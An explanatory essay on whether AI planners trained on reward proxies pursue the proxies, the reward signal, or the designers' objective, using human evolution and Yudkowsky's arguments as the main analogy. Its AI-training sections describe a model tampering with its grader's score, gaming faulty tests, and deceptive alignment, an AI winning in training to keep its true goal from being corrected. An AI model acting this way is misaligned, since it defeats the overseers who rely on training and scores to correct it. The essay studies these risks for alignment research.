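# Does a planner built on learned reward proxies pursue the proxies or the original objective?

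## Objectives, rewards, proxies and planners

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward signal scores the result, and behavior that led to a good score becomes more likely. Animals learn partly in this way, and engineers use the method to train AI systems, including large language models. The signal usually measures a proxy, something easier to detect that tends to accompany the objective of the training. A system that only repeats what worked before may never expose the difference between the proxy and the objective, but one that can also plan is more likely to, because planning can find ways to get one without the other. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, have not settled what such a planner will aim at. They often argue from humans, the only general planners that evolution has produced.

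Natural selection and learning both help explain why a woman plans a trip to buy ice cream. Over many generations, natural selection spread the gene variants whose carriers left more offspring, and while food was scarce, those carriers tended to be the ones who ate fat when they could get it. During her lifetime, her brain has rewarded her for eating fat, and she has learned where to find it.

The *original objective* is what a designer wants from a system or, if there is no designer, what the selection process favors. In evolution it is *inclusive genetic fitness*, an organism's success in spreading its gene variants through its offspring and other relatives. A sister's children count because she has an even chance of sharing any given variant. Natural selection has no intentions, so "objective" is a figure of speech here.

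Many steps separate eating from reproducing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (2007) traces them for a squirrel, which eats a nut, stores part of it as fat, burns the fat through the winter, survives, mates, and has young. A squirrel's brain can't follow that chain, but its body can detect calories within minutes or hours, and natural selection tied reward to the calories. Fat and sugar thus became proxies. A *proxy* is something that correlated with the original objective during training and that the process rewards, or the system pursues, in place of that objective.

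### Events and signals

In everyday speech, "reward" can mean either ice cream or its effect in the brain. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, follow psychologists in distinguishing rewards, which are objects or events, from reward signals, which certain neurons produce. Computer scientists tend to blur the distinction because in their formalism a reward is just a number that arrives at each step, whatever its source. Below, a *rewarding event*, which psychologists also call a reinforcer, is the thing in the world that triggers the reward signal, such as eating fat. The *reward signal* is the internal or computed quantity that strengthens whatever behaviour preceded it.

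The reward signal and the rewarding event can each occur without the other. Animals with no unmet needs will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain, which gives them the signal without any food. A woman who eats more after a large dinner may get little of the signal from the food. Ice cream made with a fat substitute has the taste but few of the calories, so whether eating it counts as the rewarding event depends on whether the event is defined by taste or by calories.

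Singh and colleagues cite a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow in which rhesus monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles for hours without getting a treat. They conclude that evolution probably made exploring and manipulating things rewarding in themselves. They also distinguish a *fitness function*, which scores an animal's whole history of interactions with its environment, from a *reward function*, which supplies the signals the animal learns from along the way. The two functions may rank the same pair of actions differently.

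### Learning from reward

Suppose the woman, as a child, wanders into a shop and tastes ice cream. The fat triggers a reward signal, which strengthens the brain connections that were active shortly before, including those that led her into the shop. The next time she passes, she is more likely to go in. This learning doesn't require her to know why fat was good for her ancestors, or even to predict what is inside the shop.

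Most accounts of reward learning do add a prediction. A *value estimate* is a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or a plan. The standard way of learning one compares each prediction with the next. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the idea with a driver who expects a 30-minute trip home and, after 25 minutes, sits in a traffic jam with perhaps another 25 to go. The driver can shift the original forecast towards 50 minutes there and then, without waiting to arrive. The amount of the shift depends on the temporal-difference error:

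δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the learner has just left and s′ is the one it has reached. V is the estimated value of each situation, r is the reward signal received on the way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later reward. The rule adds a fraction α of the error to V(s).

Suppose the estimate is 2 for standing outside the shop and 6 for holding a cone. The girl eats nothing between the two, so r = 0. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4. With α = 0.5, the estimate for standing outside rises to 2 + 0.5 × 3.4 = 3.7. The shop front has become more attractive although no reward arrived there. If the estimate for the cone stays at 6, repeated visits will raise the estimate for standing outside to 5.4, where the error is zero and learning stops. Psychologists would call the shop front a secondary reinforcer, because it is attractive for what it predicts,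 and fat a primary reinforcer, because evolution made it rewarding.

The formula does not include the number of children the girl will have. Fitness affects the calculation only because, over many generations before she was born, it shaped the machinery that sets r.

"The signal" is also ambiguous. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes dopamine neurons as carrying reward prediction errors, so their output resembles δ more than r. When the woman gets exactly the cone she expected, r is positive and δ is zero. A planner trying to increase r would therefore buy the same cone every day, while one trying to increase δ would look for rewards better than it expected.

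### Planning

A *planner* is a part of a system that predicts the consequences of possible actions and uses those predictions to choose between them. To make the predictions, it needs a *world model*, an internal representation of how things are and what would follow from each action. For example, a woman who wants to go to a shop knows that it shuts at six, that her bicycle has a flat tyre and that a bus goes past her door. She predicts what will happen if she walks, takes the bus or stays at home, compares the outcomes and boards the bus. If she has never taken this bus before, no past reward can have strengthened that particular act.

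In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) regard this ability to combine a goal with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Psychologists test for it by training a rat to find water in a maze and then moving the water. A rat acting on a goal soon stops visiting the old spot, while one acting on habit keeps going there. Some animals can plan through several steps. Yudkowsky cites a 1970 experiment with transparent boxes, each holding the key to the next, in which one series of five led to food and another led nowhere. Chimpanzees offered the first key to each series learned to choose the one that led to food, which requires reasoning backwards from the food.

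*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer more strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible plans or other options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap holds water in because someone designed it to, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search. In the paper's terms, a system's purpose is whatever its designer or training process shaped it to do, and its goal, if it has one, is the objective its own search uses. Selection shaped the woman's ancestors for fitness, but what she is pursuing on the bus is a separate question.

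A planner predicts outcomes, compares them and chooses among them, but this procedure doesn't determine which goal it pursues. The planner may be *retargetable*, meaning that it can work on whatever goal the rest of the system supplies, just as a navigation app can find a route to any address the driver types in. If an animal already has reward circuits and value estimates when it acquires a planner, either could supply the goal.

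### Four things a planner might pursue

The woman's planning could serve the original objective, in which case she wants her gene variants to spread and treats food as a means to that. It could serve the rewarding events, in which case she wants to eat fat. Or it could serve the reward signal itself, in which case she wants a certain brain state and ice cream is one way to produce it.

It could also serve values formed under past rewards, things she came to care about because reward once strengthened the caring, whether or not they still bring reward. For example, her childhood visits may have left her attached to the corner shop, so she wants it to survive. Turner describes a similar process in AI in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Rewarding a model for picking up trash strengthens its routines for recognising and seeking out trash, and the model may end up pursuing tidiness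 without aiming for reward at all.

Often the same act serves all four. Suppose the woman's doctor has told her that she weighs too little to conceive, and the corner shop is short of customers. Buying ice cream there makes pregnancy more likely, provides fat, triggers the signal and helps keep the shop open. Someone watching her go in could not tell which of these motivated her.

Ten years later she is healthy and well fed. The shop has closed, a developer is about to pull the building down, and she has one free afternoon.

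| What her planning serves | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| The original objective: more copies of her gene variants | Go to a fertility clinic and arrange to donate eggs |
| The rewarding events: eating fat | Take the bus to another shop and eat ice cream |
| The reward signal: activity in her reward circuits | Take a drug that sets off the activity without any food |
| Values formed under past rewards: the survival of the old shop | Spend a tedious afternoon collecting signatures to save the building |

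A real person might be drawn to several of these, and a planner can weigh more than one goal. The list also leaves out some views. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that the mind tries to estimate a hidden quantity, "basic value", and that a reward signal is evidence about it, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. On this view, the drug would work like an optical illusion, and a woman who understood what it did would discount the result.

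The phrase "obtaining reinforcement" could mean getting the ice cream or taking the drug. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the source of the best-known answer to the question, says that the first human planners reasoned about "how to get the existing reinforcers". His examples, calories and sex, are events. But the essay uses "reward signal" both for events that correlated with reproduction and for what the brain generates in response to fatty food. The woman takes the bus if reinforcers are events, but she takes the drug if they are signals in the brain.

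*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes three goals that a trained AI model might pursue. These are a high score on its current task, the reinforcement of each individual action during training, and deployment by its developers, whatever its score.

### Telling the candidates apart

A planner's behaviour reveals which target it pursues only when the targets call for different actions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent's route will show which goal it learned, provided it can still find its way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a similar case that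 occurred in practice, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run right. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where a system remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there.

The same difficulty arises in language models with *reward-seeking*, in which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards determine its behaviour. The *grader* is the process that scores a model's outputs in training or testing. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing the grader's judgment behaves identically to one pursuing the intended objective as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

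Even when the targets diverge, a planner's choice is evidence of which one it pursues only if it knows about the options. A woman who has never heard of the drug will not take it, however much she cares about the signal. Nobody before the twentieth century could have aimed at inclusive genetic fitness as such, because nobody had the concept. Their failure to pursue it may therefore reflect gaps in their world models, and is weaker evidence of what they would have wanted had they known about it.

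The four candidates carry over to AI fairly easily. Suppose engineers want a program that works, and a grader runs a set of tests on the code a model writes. Passing the tests is the rewarding event, and the score that training uses to adjust the model is the reward signal. If one of the tests is faulty, a model that pursues what the engineers want will write correct code and fail that test. A model that aims to pass the tests will write code that satisfies the faulty one. A model that pursues the score will alter the grader's record if it gets the chance. A model that has merely learned to favor neat code may keep tidying and ignore the tests.

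Natural selection and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, are both forms of *local search*, which improves a system through small changes, each kept only if it helps immediately. The parallel is loose, though, because evolution worked on two levels. Selection built the reward circuits over generations, and those circuits then trained each brain within a lifetime. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly distinguishes a terminal goal that operates across generations from instrumental goals, such as keeping body temperature steady, that operate within one life. In AI training, people usually design the grader and gradient descent does the learning, so writers sometimes compare gradient descent to selection and sometimes to the learning of a single animal.

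For evolution, the question is what planning served when it first appeared in animals that already had rewards for food and sex, and what it serves in people now. For AI, the question is whether a model that becomes a general planner during training will pursue what its designers wanted, the events its grader rewards, the score, or a value it learned from earlier rewards. The two answers may differ because engineers can inspect a model partway through training and change the grader, neither of which was possible in natural selection.

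## The case that a planner pursues the rewards already in place

Yudkowsky made his case in two blog posts from November 2007. *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* explains why animals came to learn from rewards for immediate outcomes such as getting calories. *Thou Art Godshatter* argues that the first human ancestors capable of general planning used that ability to get more of what already rewarded them. The argument depends largely on reward learning having appeared before planning.

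### Slow selection and narrow brains

Natural selection acts on what actually happens, so a gene variant that makes squirrels eat more nuts will spread if its carriers leave more young, and no part of the process has to represent why. The chain from eating a nut to leaving young includes digestion, a winter spent living on stored fat, mating and pregnancy. Yudkowsky holds that only a human brain can imagine a chain so long and varied.

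Selection is also very slow. By his estimate, a simple beneficial mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread through a population, and machinery with many interdependent parts takes thousands or even millions. A nut tree dies long before that, so squirrels can't be born knowing where the nut trees are and need brains that can learn it within a lifetime. These brains learn quickly but narrowly. A squirrel can learn the way to a tree but will never work out how to build a glider, whereas selection did eventually produce flying squirrels.

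Yudkowsky uses an experiment that Döhl reported in 1970 to show how far animal foresight reaches. Chimpanzees worked back from the food through five transparent boxes to the right key, so planning backwards from a goal isn't unique to humans. But they could see every box, and every step involved the same kind of action, opening a lock with a key. A squirrel that ate for the sake of its offspring would have to reason through several months of steps that it can't see and that each follow different rules.

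Yudkowsky added that, as far as he knew, no non-primate species could solve the box problem. Simpler planning is more widespread. Braeuer (2015) cites studies in which New Caledonian crows and rooks, as well as apes, picked suitable tools before using them. The apes in Braeuer's own experiment prepared little in advance, making fewer than two tools per trial for a task that needed eight, though they could make more once they had started. Fragaszy and colleagues (2003) gave flat mazes to four chimpanzees and three capuchin monkeys, which solved more of them without error than chance would predict. Planning therefore didn't begin with human ancestors. Still, all these tasks are far simpler than connecting a meal with descendants, and Yudkowsky's argument depends only on that difference.

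### Why reward attaches to nearby events

An animal that can't foresee consequences can still learn from them if they arrive soon enough. Yudkowsky asks why a bird doesn't learn to fly by noticing which wing strokes lead to more eggs. By the time the eggs came, the bird would have flapped its wings too many times to tell which strokes had helped. It can learn from a lurch in the air, which comes immediately after the stroke.

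Reward learning isn't trivial to build. To learn what to eat, an animal needs a way to group similar tastes, a sensor in the gut for calories or indigestion, and a process that strengthens the impulse to eat whatever tastes like the last good meal. Yudkowsky thinks this could evolve far more easily than a brain that pictures its own digestion, let alone its own reproduction.

Selection made calories rewarding over many generations, because ancestors that found them rewarding left more young. The squirrel then learns within a few days which tastes bring calories. Yudkowsky describes the built-in reward as an implicit belief that calories lead to reproduction. The squirrel can't revise that belief, so it will keep seeking calories even if they become harmful.

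He extends the same account beyond food to other things that became rewarding, including building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings, discovering important truths, forming alliances and arguing persuasively. His conclusion describes human motives in general only if the existing rewards cover most of what people want, but he doesn't show that each of these things has its own reward circuit.

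### Planning joins the rewards

Yudkowsky writes that when ancestral humans became able to reason across domains, they "reasoned consequentially about how to get the existing reinforcers". A man who already liked fatty meat could now dig a pit to trap deer on a path they used, although no pit had ever fed him. He would dig it because he liked meat, and he needed no concept of fitness, which nobody would have for thousands of years.

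Yudkowsky calls this "a relatively simple hack", and "vastly simpler" than rebuilding the brain as a fitness maximizer. While the earlier steps in the argument explain why the rewards existed, this difference in simplicity is meant to explain why the planner adopted them as goals.

Near the end of the essay he gives another reason: the first brains were much less general than selection and could use only short-term desires. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a mind that understood fitness from the start. If the obstacle was that early brains couldn't work with so distant a goal, that mind might well acquire it. If the obstacle is that selection can't quickly rebuild a working system, old drives should persist even after a species learns what fitness is. Humans have had the concept for about a century, too short a time for selection to have much effect, so it's hard to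 tell from human history which explanation is right.

### What an engineer would have done

Yudkowsky imagines an engineer who owns a robot with built-in drives for food, sex and exploration, and who has just invented a general planner. He says the engineer would restate the drives as beliefs, such as "fatty foods and sex usually improve your inclusive fitness", make fitness the planner's only goal, and remove the drives. The redesigned robot would never invent condoms, because they reduce fitness. And because beliefs change with the evidence, it would stop eating fatty food if that stopped improving its fitness.

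Yudkowsky argues that a planner without hunger would still eat if it wanted descendants and knew that starved creatures have none. Curiosity seems harder to replace, because the most useful discoveries often come from investigating things for no particular reason, and a planner might refuse to investigate without one. Yudkowsky replies that knowing such investigation has often been useful gives the planner a reason. He also accepts grim implications, including that a grandmother of this kind would look after her grandchildren until she used more of the family's resources than she contributed, and then kill herself.

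Both replies assume that the planner knows what causes reproductive success. Yudkowsky concedes that without this knowledge, an agent trying to maximize fitness "would fall flat on its face", because biologists worked out the full range of causes only in the last century. He therefore imagines creatures born with the concept of fitness and a library of strategies for promoting it. Such creatures may be possible in principle, but the library is a large part of what selection would have had to build into them.

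Selection would also have had to replace hunger with a desire for fitness one step at a time. A mutation that removed hunger would kill an animal that didn't already believe food promotes fitness, and one that added the belief would do nothing for an animal with no desire for fitness. An engineer can make both changes together and test the result, but selection keeps a change only if it helps immediately. Yudkowsky says evolution can't "refactor", a programmer's word for reorganizing the whole structure of a working program.

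His claim is about what selection produces first, and he allows that a billion more years of it might produce true fitness maximizers. His example is *The Mote in God's Eye*, a novel by Niven and Pournelle in which an intelligent species has stayed biological too long and is gradually turning into such maximizers.

### Organisms as adaptation-executers

The idea that people don't pursue fitness was already familiar in evolutionary psychology. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation executers" rather than fitness maximizers. People's behaviour comes from the mechanisms they inherited through selection, together with their present circumstances. Selection can't adjust what a particular person does in a particular situation.

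Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman, Susan, who salts her eggs. Someone who treats people as fitness maximizers will ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. They would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism fitted the body's need for salt and the salt supply in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. The answer may explain Susan's behaviour even if the salt is bad for her.

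A chess program both executes instructions and tries to win, because it scores positions by how close they are to winning and picks its moves by the scores. The two descriptions of Susan would be compatible in the same way only if something in her brain scored options by their effect on her gene variants. If "maximizing fitness" means only that selection shaped her preferences, it is true of everything she does and can't be used to predict whether she will reach for the salt.

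Yudkowsky adopted the phrase, which Read the Sequences, an online edition of his essays, credits to Tooby and Cosmides in a footnote. But he disagrees with them about whether a fitness maximizer could exist. They thought some human mechanisms do seek goals, but probably immediate ones, such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". They wrote that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system", though they noted that some biologists took a somewhat different view.

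If Tooby and Cosmides are right that a fitness maximizer can't be built, that alone explains why selection didn't build one. Yudkowsky thinks one is possible, so he needs the claim about simplicity to explain why selection built something else. He also adds a history that their account lacks. His planner gets its goals from an older system of reward learning, whereas on their account selection might have wired in a goal like "protect your infant" directly.

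### Three meanings of "simpler"

*Thou Art Godshatter* conflates three claims in its comparison: that the rewards came first, that connecting a planner to them took fewer changes, and that the resulting mind has a shorter description.

Yudkowsky argues well that reward learning came before planning. Many animals learn from reward, but only humans reason across domains as widely as the argument requires, and he gives good reasons why reward learning should evolve more easily than such reasoning. This order doesn't determine the planner's goal, because a new planner could have come with a new goal even though existing rewards were available for it to use.

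Yudkowsky explains why turning every drive into a belief would take many coordinated changes, but he only asserts that connecting a planner to the old rewards would take few. The gut sensor responds to food the animal has eaten, whereas a planner must compare meals it has only imagined, so some part of the brain has to score imagined meals. Learned value estimates could do this if the brain can apply them to imagined situations, but he doesn't describe the connection or say how many mutations it would need.

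He also considers only two designs, one that reuses the rewards and one that replaces them all. Selection could instead have kept every existing drive and added a strong desire for as many children as possible. This desire would only roughly match inclusive fitness, since it leaves out nieces and nephews, but it requires no knowledge of genetics. The 2007 posts don't explain why it would be harder to add than a desire for status.

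The claim about specification has the least support in the posts, and some of their language suggests the opposite. Yudkowsky describes human motives as "a thousand shards of desire" left over from one pure goal, and one goal sounds shorter to specify than a thousand. However, the fitness planner also needs its inborn library, and the length of that library depends on how much the planner could learn for itself. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the claim about specification, because a design that is short to write down may still be out of reach of a process that has to improve with every small step.

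### The 2022 list

Yudkowsky applied the argument to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that training hard on an exact *loss function*, the number that training reduces, doesn't create a system that pursues that function in new settings. His evidence is that natural selection optimized humans' ancestors for passing on their genes, yet humans don't explicitly pursue that goal. He expects the first solutions that any realistic search finds to do well on the loss function without aiming at it.

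The 2022 argument keeps the idea that search finds the easy thing first, but it leaves out reward learning, the middle step of the 2007 argument, so its conclusion is weaker. In 2007 Yudkowsky said a planner would pursue the existing reinforcers, whereas in 2022 he mainly said what it would not pursue. The 2022 conclusion would fit an AI that sought high scores or one that had become attached to tidy code.

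His description of the target also changed. In 2007 he described inclusive fitness as a highly abstract concept, so subtle that an agent would need a library of knowledge to pursue it. In 2022 it stands in for a "very simple loss function". Both descriptions can be true, because counting surviving copies of a gene variant is easy and working out what will produce them is hard. But the 2007 argument relied partly on the concept being difficult, and that reason doesn't apply when an AI's objective is easy to understand.

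The list gives another reason to expect a system's planning skill to improve more than its goals do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that leads to the right behaviour in training. Yudkowsky also claims that human behaviour diverged from fitness only late in the rise of modern humans, when technology, including contraception, advanced rapidly. By his rough dates, that rise took 50,000 years, and behaviour was still broadly in line with fitness when farming arrived about 40,000 years in.

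In one place he comes close to separating rewarding events from reward signals, arguing that current methods can at best aim an AI at its reward or its sensory input, and that nobody knows how to aim it at particular things in the world. He grants that humans did end up caring, "at least partially", about things in the world, along with many things inside themselves. This remark is hard to square with his 2007 examples of calories and sex, which suggested that people ordinarily aim at outside events.

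Other researchers give more weight to learning within a lifetime. Steven Byrnes, answering a question in CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), wrote that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its reward function, and that the algorithm then runs during life. He contrasted this with a school that includes Tooby and Cosmides, and thought Yudkowsky was closer to that school. His view of Yudkowsky fits the 2022 list better than the 2007 posts, where the squirrel's brain does much of the learning.

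### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, devoted a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to the argument. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they use evolution as a warning to anyone who thinks that selecting AIs for friendly responses will produce friendly AIs. The book's online supplements go into more detail and revise the 2007 story in several places.

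In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that planning evolved gradually. A beaver that finds a leak can probably adopt the aim of stopping it, pick up some twigs, and look for different ones if the first ones break. Small amounts of prediction and planning helped animals long before any reached a human level; otherwise, they argue, a mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's. On this account, each small improvement had to help the animal get something it could already detect, so there was never a finished planner that still needed a goal. This is a better reason to expect planners to serve existing rewards than the single "hack" described in 2007.

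The supplement *Human Values Are Contingent* argues that the outcome depends on whether a need arises before or after the ability to reason about it. Human ancestors needed allies before they could reason explicitly about alliances, so evolution gave them friendship and a general warmth that extends to strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. These aliens might have evolved a precise instinct for how much ancestry they share with each individual, such as 50 percent or 12.5 percent, and no feeling for anyone unrelated. That instinct would track relatedness, a central part of inclusive fitness, much more closely than human affection does. The example is speculative, but it suggests that a more capable mind might acquire goals closer to the original objective.

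*A lot of people want kids* also changes the list of things people pursue, to friendship, love, family and children, which Yudkowsky and Soares call proxies. To separate children from genes, they imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality alone. They expect most parents to want it eventually, though they accept that a few people may really care about their genes. No such treatment exists to test the prediction. Even if it is right, it shows only that parents don't want copies of their DNA, which leaves open whether love for a child is a search for reward or a value that reward helped to form.

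The most important change concerns how strongly evolution and gradient descent favour simple solutions. In 2022 Yudkowsky mocked readers who would dismiss the comparison with evolution because "gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck". In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, he and Soares call that bottleneck the most important difference they know of. The human genome has about 3 billion bases at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. Selection adds only a handful of bits per generation, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts billions or trillions of numbers. Llama 3.1, a language model they discuss, has 405 billion of these numbers, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. They conclude that selection favours simple solutions "much more sharply than does gradient descent".

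They draw a pessimistic lesson from this. Genes that build sincere friends were a compact way to make ancestors look like good friends. Gradient descent has room for many other ways to look friendly, so an AI may well learn one of those. But the same difference weakens the 2007 argument for AI. With that much room, the alternative to reusing an existing reward is less likely to be too long to encode, so gradient descent has less need to reuse one. It can also change every part of a network a little at each step, which makes a coordinated redesign easier than it is for natural selection, although each step still has to improve the score.

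Language models also develop in a different order from animals. In Yudkowsky's account of evolution, the rewards were in place long before any brain could represent fitness. Developers first train language models to predict human text, which gives them a broad world model, and do most of the reward training afterwards. A language model can often describe what its developers want before it has received any reward.

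## The case that enough training points a planner at the original objective

Yudkowsky's argument explains where a new planner gets its first goals, but it doesn't show that the planner keeps them. On a rival view, the proxies are temporary because, as training continues in more varied conditions, each one eventually leads to a worse result than the original objective would have, and local search gradually replaces it with a goal closer to that objective.

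The argument comes from an online debate among AI safety researchers about "wrapper-minds", a term from nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022). A wrapper-mind is a general problem-solver whose every action must serve one fixed goal. Critics saw no reason why advanced agents should take this form. Defenders replied that any process of repeated small corrections pushes agents towards this form, and their fixed goal towards whatever the process selects for.

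### Why every fixed proxy eventually fails

The defenders accept that many systems never need an explicit goal. A pocket calculator works without one, and in a narrow setting a few well-fitted habits are as effective as planning and faster. Their argument is about systems trained on very different situations, including some that are entirely new.

Suppose engineers train an AI to win boat races. It can memorize the turns if they use one course, or learn to follow the buoys if they use twenty similar ones. Then they put the race in outer space, replace the steering with raw engine controls, or have the AI design a boat or coach a human pilot. Following buoys doesn't help it coach, for example. Winning is the only thing the rewarded outcomes have in common, so any simpler target will fail in at least one of these settings.

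The AI's memory is also too limited to store a routine for every setting, so it needs something that generates new routines when the old ones don't apply. In practice, that means a planner. An early, weak planner might sometimes work on winning and sometimes on making the boat turn in graceful loops. Working on winning would make the boat win more often, so training would strengthen both the planner and the tendency to use it for winning. Training would strengthen neither when the planner worked on loops. After many races, the AI would have a powerful planner that it used almost entirely to win.

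In some races, the boat also has barely enough fuel to finish first, so an AI that spends even a little on loops will lose. It can't know in advance which races will be like this, so the safest policy is to gather whatever resources it can and spend them only on winning. The defenders conclude that training would remove competing goals as well as correct the main one.

They also argue that a planner's goal has to improve along with its abilities. A weak planner can pursue a rough proxy without much harm because it rarely finds ways to satisfy the proxy without achieving the objective. A stronger planner finds many such ways, so its results get worse unless its goal moves closer to the objective. If that is right, any training process that produces a very capable planner must have corrected its goal along the way. The argument is appealing because the usual worry about proxies, that strong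 optimization breaks them, becomes a reason to expect training to fix them.

The goal in question is winning races, and the defenders don't expect this pressure to produce an AI that tampers with its own score.

### A closer proxy is still a proxy

Even defenders of this view expect gradient descent to give the planner a proxy rather than exactly the right goal, but they think the proxy gets closer to the original objective as training becomes more varied. They accept that this process can stop partway, and they think it did in humans.

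A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why variety helps and why its help runs out. Suppose the proxy and the objective call for different actions in a fraction f of episodes, and that training draws its episodes independently. The chance that n episodes include no such conflict is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If the proxy fails in one episode in a thousand (f = 0.001), the chance that it never fails during training is about 37% for 1,000 episodes and about 0.005% for 10,000. Ten times as much training therefore makes at least one failure nearly certain.

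Suppose training then replaces this proxy with a better one that conflicts with the objective in only one episode in 100,000. The chance that 10,000 episodes include no conflict is now about 90%. The incentive to correct the goal also shrinks. If the AI loses one point in each conflict, the first proxy lowered its average score by 0.001, while the second lowers it by 0.00001. Engineers can partly compensate by seeking out the episodes in which the AI falls furthest short of the best possible score, an approach called minimax regret, but only if they can generate those episodes.

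The calculation covers only whether a conflict occurs. The critics' main objections concern what happens after one does.

### What training corrects after a failure

Suppose the boat AI's goal is to pass buoys, and it loses a race because the buoys led it away from the finish. Training could change this goal, or it could leave the goal alone and improve the AI's world model, so that the AI learns that its trainers reward finishing first. An employee who learns exactly what her manager checks may do better at her appraisals without sharing the manager's aims. Similarly, an AI could know the exact code that computes its reward and still have a different goal.

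It could then score as well as an AI that truly wanted to win. If it expects training to change its goals after a poor result, it has a reason to win every race so that it can pass buoys later. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. Training that depends only on results can't distinguish the two AIs, so it doesn't favor the one with the intended goal.

The defenders answer that such an AI would behave as if it had the intended goal except in the rare situations where it could safely stop pretending, and that more varied training leaves fewer of those situations. But behaving this way doesn't show that the planner pursues the intended goal, which is what the dispute is about. The remaining situations also matter most, because a capable planner would try to bring them about. Engineers can train on only a tiny fraction of possible situations, so they would have to guess in advance which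 ones such an AI would try to bring about.

Critics also suspect that the argument is circular. Whenever they describe a capable AI that ended training with the wrong goal, a defender can say that the training wasn't varied enough. If "enough" means however much it takes to produce the right goal, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing about any real training run. In response, the defenders stopped relying on an ideal, unlimited training process and put more emphasis on the planner's ability to invent strategies. This version is better because it makes a prediction that could turn out to be false, which is that as training produces more inventive planners, their goals should move closer to the objective.

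A further objection is that the calculation wrongly assumes the AI's behaviour has no effect on which episodes it encounters. In reinforcement learning, the AI's choices largely determine what it gets feedback on. If a boat circles in a lagoon early in training and scores points there, training strengthens the circling. The boat then seldom reaches the finish line, so it gets few chances to learn that finishing would earn more reward.

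The critics' clearest example is a chess program that has already learned to protect its king. Its engineers now reward it only for moving the king, undefended, towards the enemy pawns. The program never tries this, so it never earns the reward that would reinforce the new behaviour. A million more games would make little difference, because its habits keep it from playing the games that would correct them. The defenders reply that an AI can't become inventive without trying unusual things, so training that produces a general planner would also produce wide exploration. That seems plausible for early training, but less convincing once the AI can choose what to explore, because it can then investigate whatever is useful for its own goals.

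### A planner that accepts any goal

Many of the critics' objections rest on the idea that the planner is retargetable. nostalgebraist describes human abilities this way, as general tools that people can use for many goals and that don't need a single fixed goal above them.

There are good reasons for training to produce a planner that can take on different goals. Once the boat AI knows it needs a faster hull, thinking about victory won't help it choose the shape. Its planner needs to take "design a faster hull" as its goal one day and "find lighter materials" the next. Improving that planner helps with every task, including those the engineers never rewarded. Training can therefore keep improving the planner without tying it to the original objective, and a better planner helps an AI that secretly pursues buoys as much as one that pursues victory.

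The defenders accept that the planner would be general. They argue that something must still choose its goals, and that training would shape it to choose goals that lead to winning. This is a good reply, but it weakens the conclusion, because whatever chooses the goals might be a collection of separate drives, each active in its own circumstances, like hunger before dinner and curiosity after it. If that collection does well in every training episode, training has no errors left to correct and so would not turn it into a single desire to win.

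One critic considers the same problem in humans by imagining a mutation that takes over a person's planning, so that every plan she makes serves her inclusive genetic fitness. She is as clever as before, but she now uses all her intelligence to spread her gene variants. Natural selection might well favour this mutation, depending on the circumstances, but it might not, because working out how each choice will affect her descendants takes time and energy.

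The critic mainly argues that the mutation probably isn't available. It would have to connect the brain's planning machinery to a concept of fitness, which a person has to learn and may never learn, and a small change to her DNA seems unlikely to do that. Selection can still influence her plans indirectly, by making food or sex more attractive, but she remains free to plan for anything else she likes. Even if a design is the best possible and would be stable once it existed, there may be no series of small improvements that leads to it.

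The experiment applies imperfectly to AI. If a language model already has a concept of what its developers want, gradient descent would only have to connect the planner to that concept, which removes one of the obstacles in human evolution. The connection still might not form, because the model could use the concept only to predict which answers will score well.

### How long the planner stays under selection

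Yudkowsky's remark in *Thou Art Godshatter* about a billion more years of selection is compatible with the conclusion that defenders of wrapper-minds draw. He therefore disagrees with them less about the direction selection pushes than about whether it has enough time to get there.

At 25 years per generation, a billion years contains 40 million generations, while the 50,000 years that Yudkowsky gives for the rise of modern humans contain 2,000. At the speeds he estimates for natural selection, 2,000 generations is enough to adjust appetites and fears somewhat, but probably not to form a new connection between planning and fitness.

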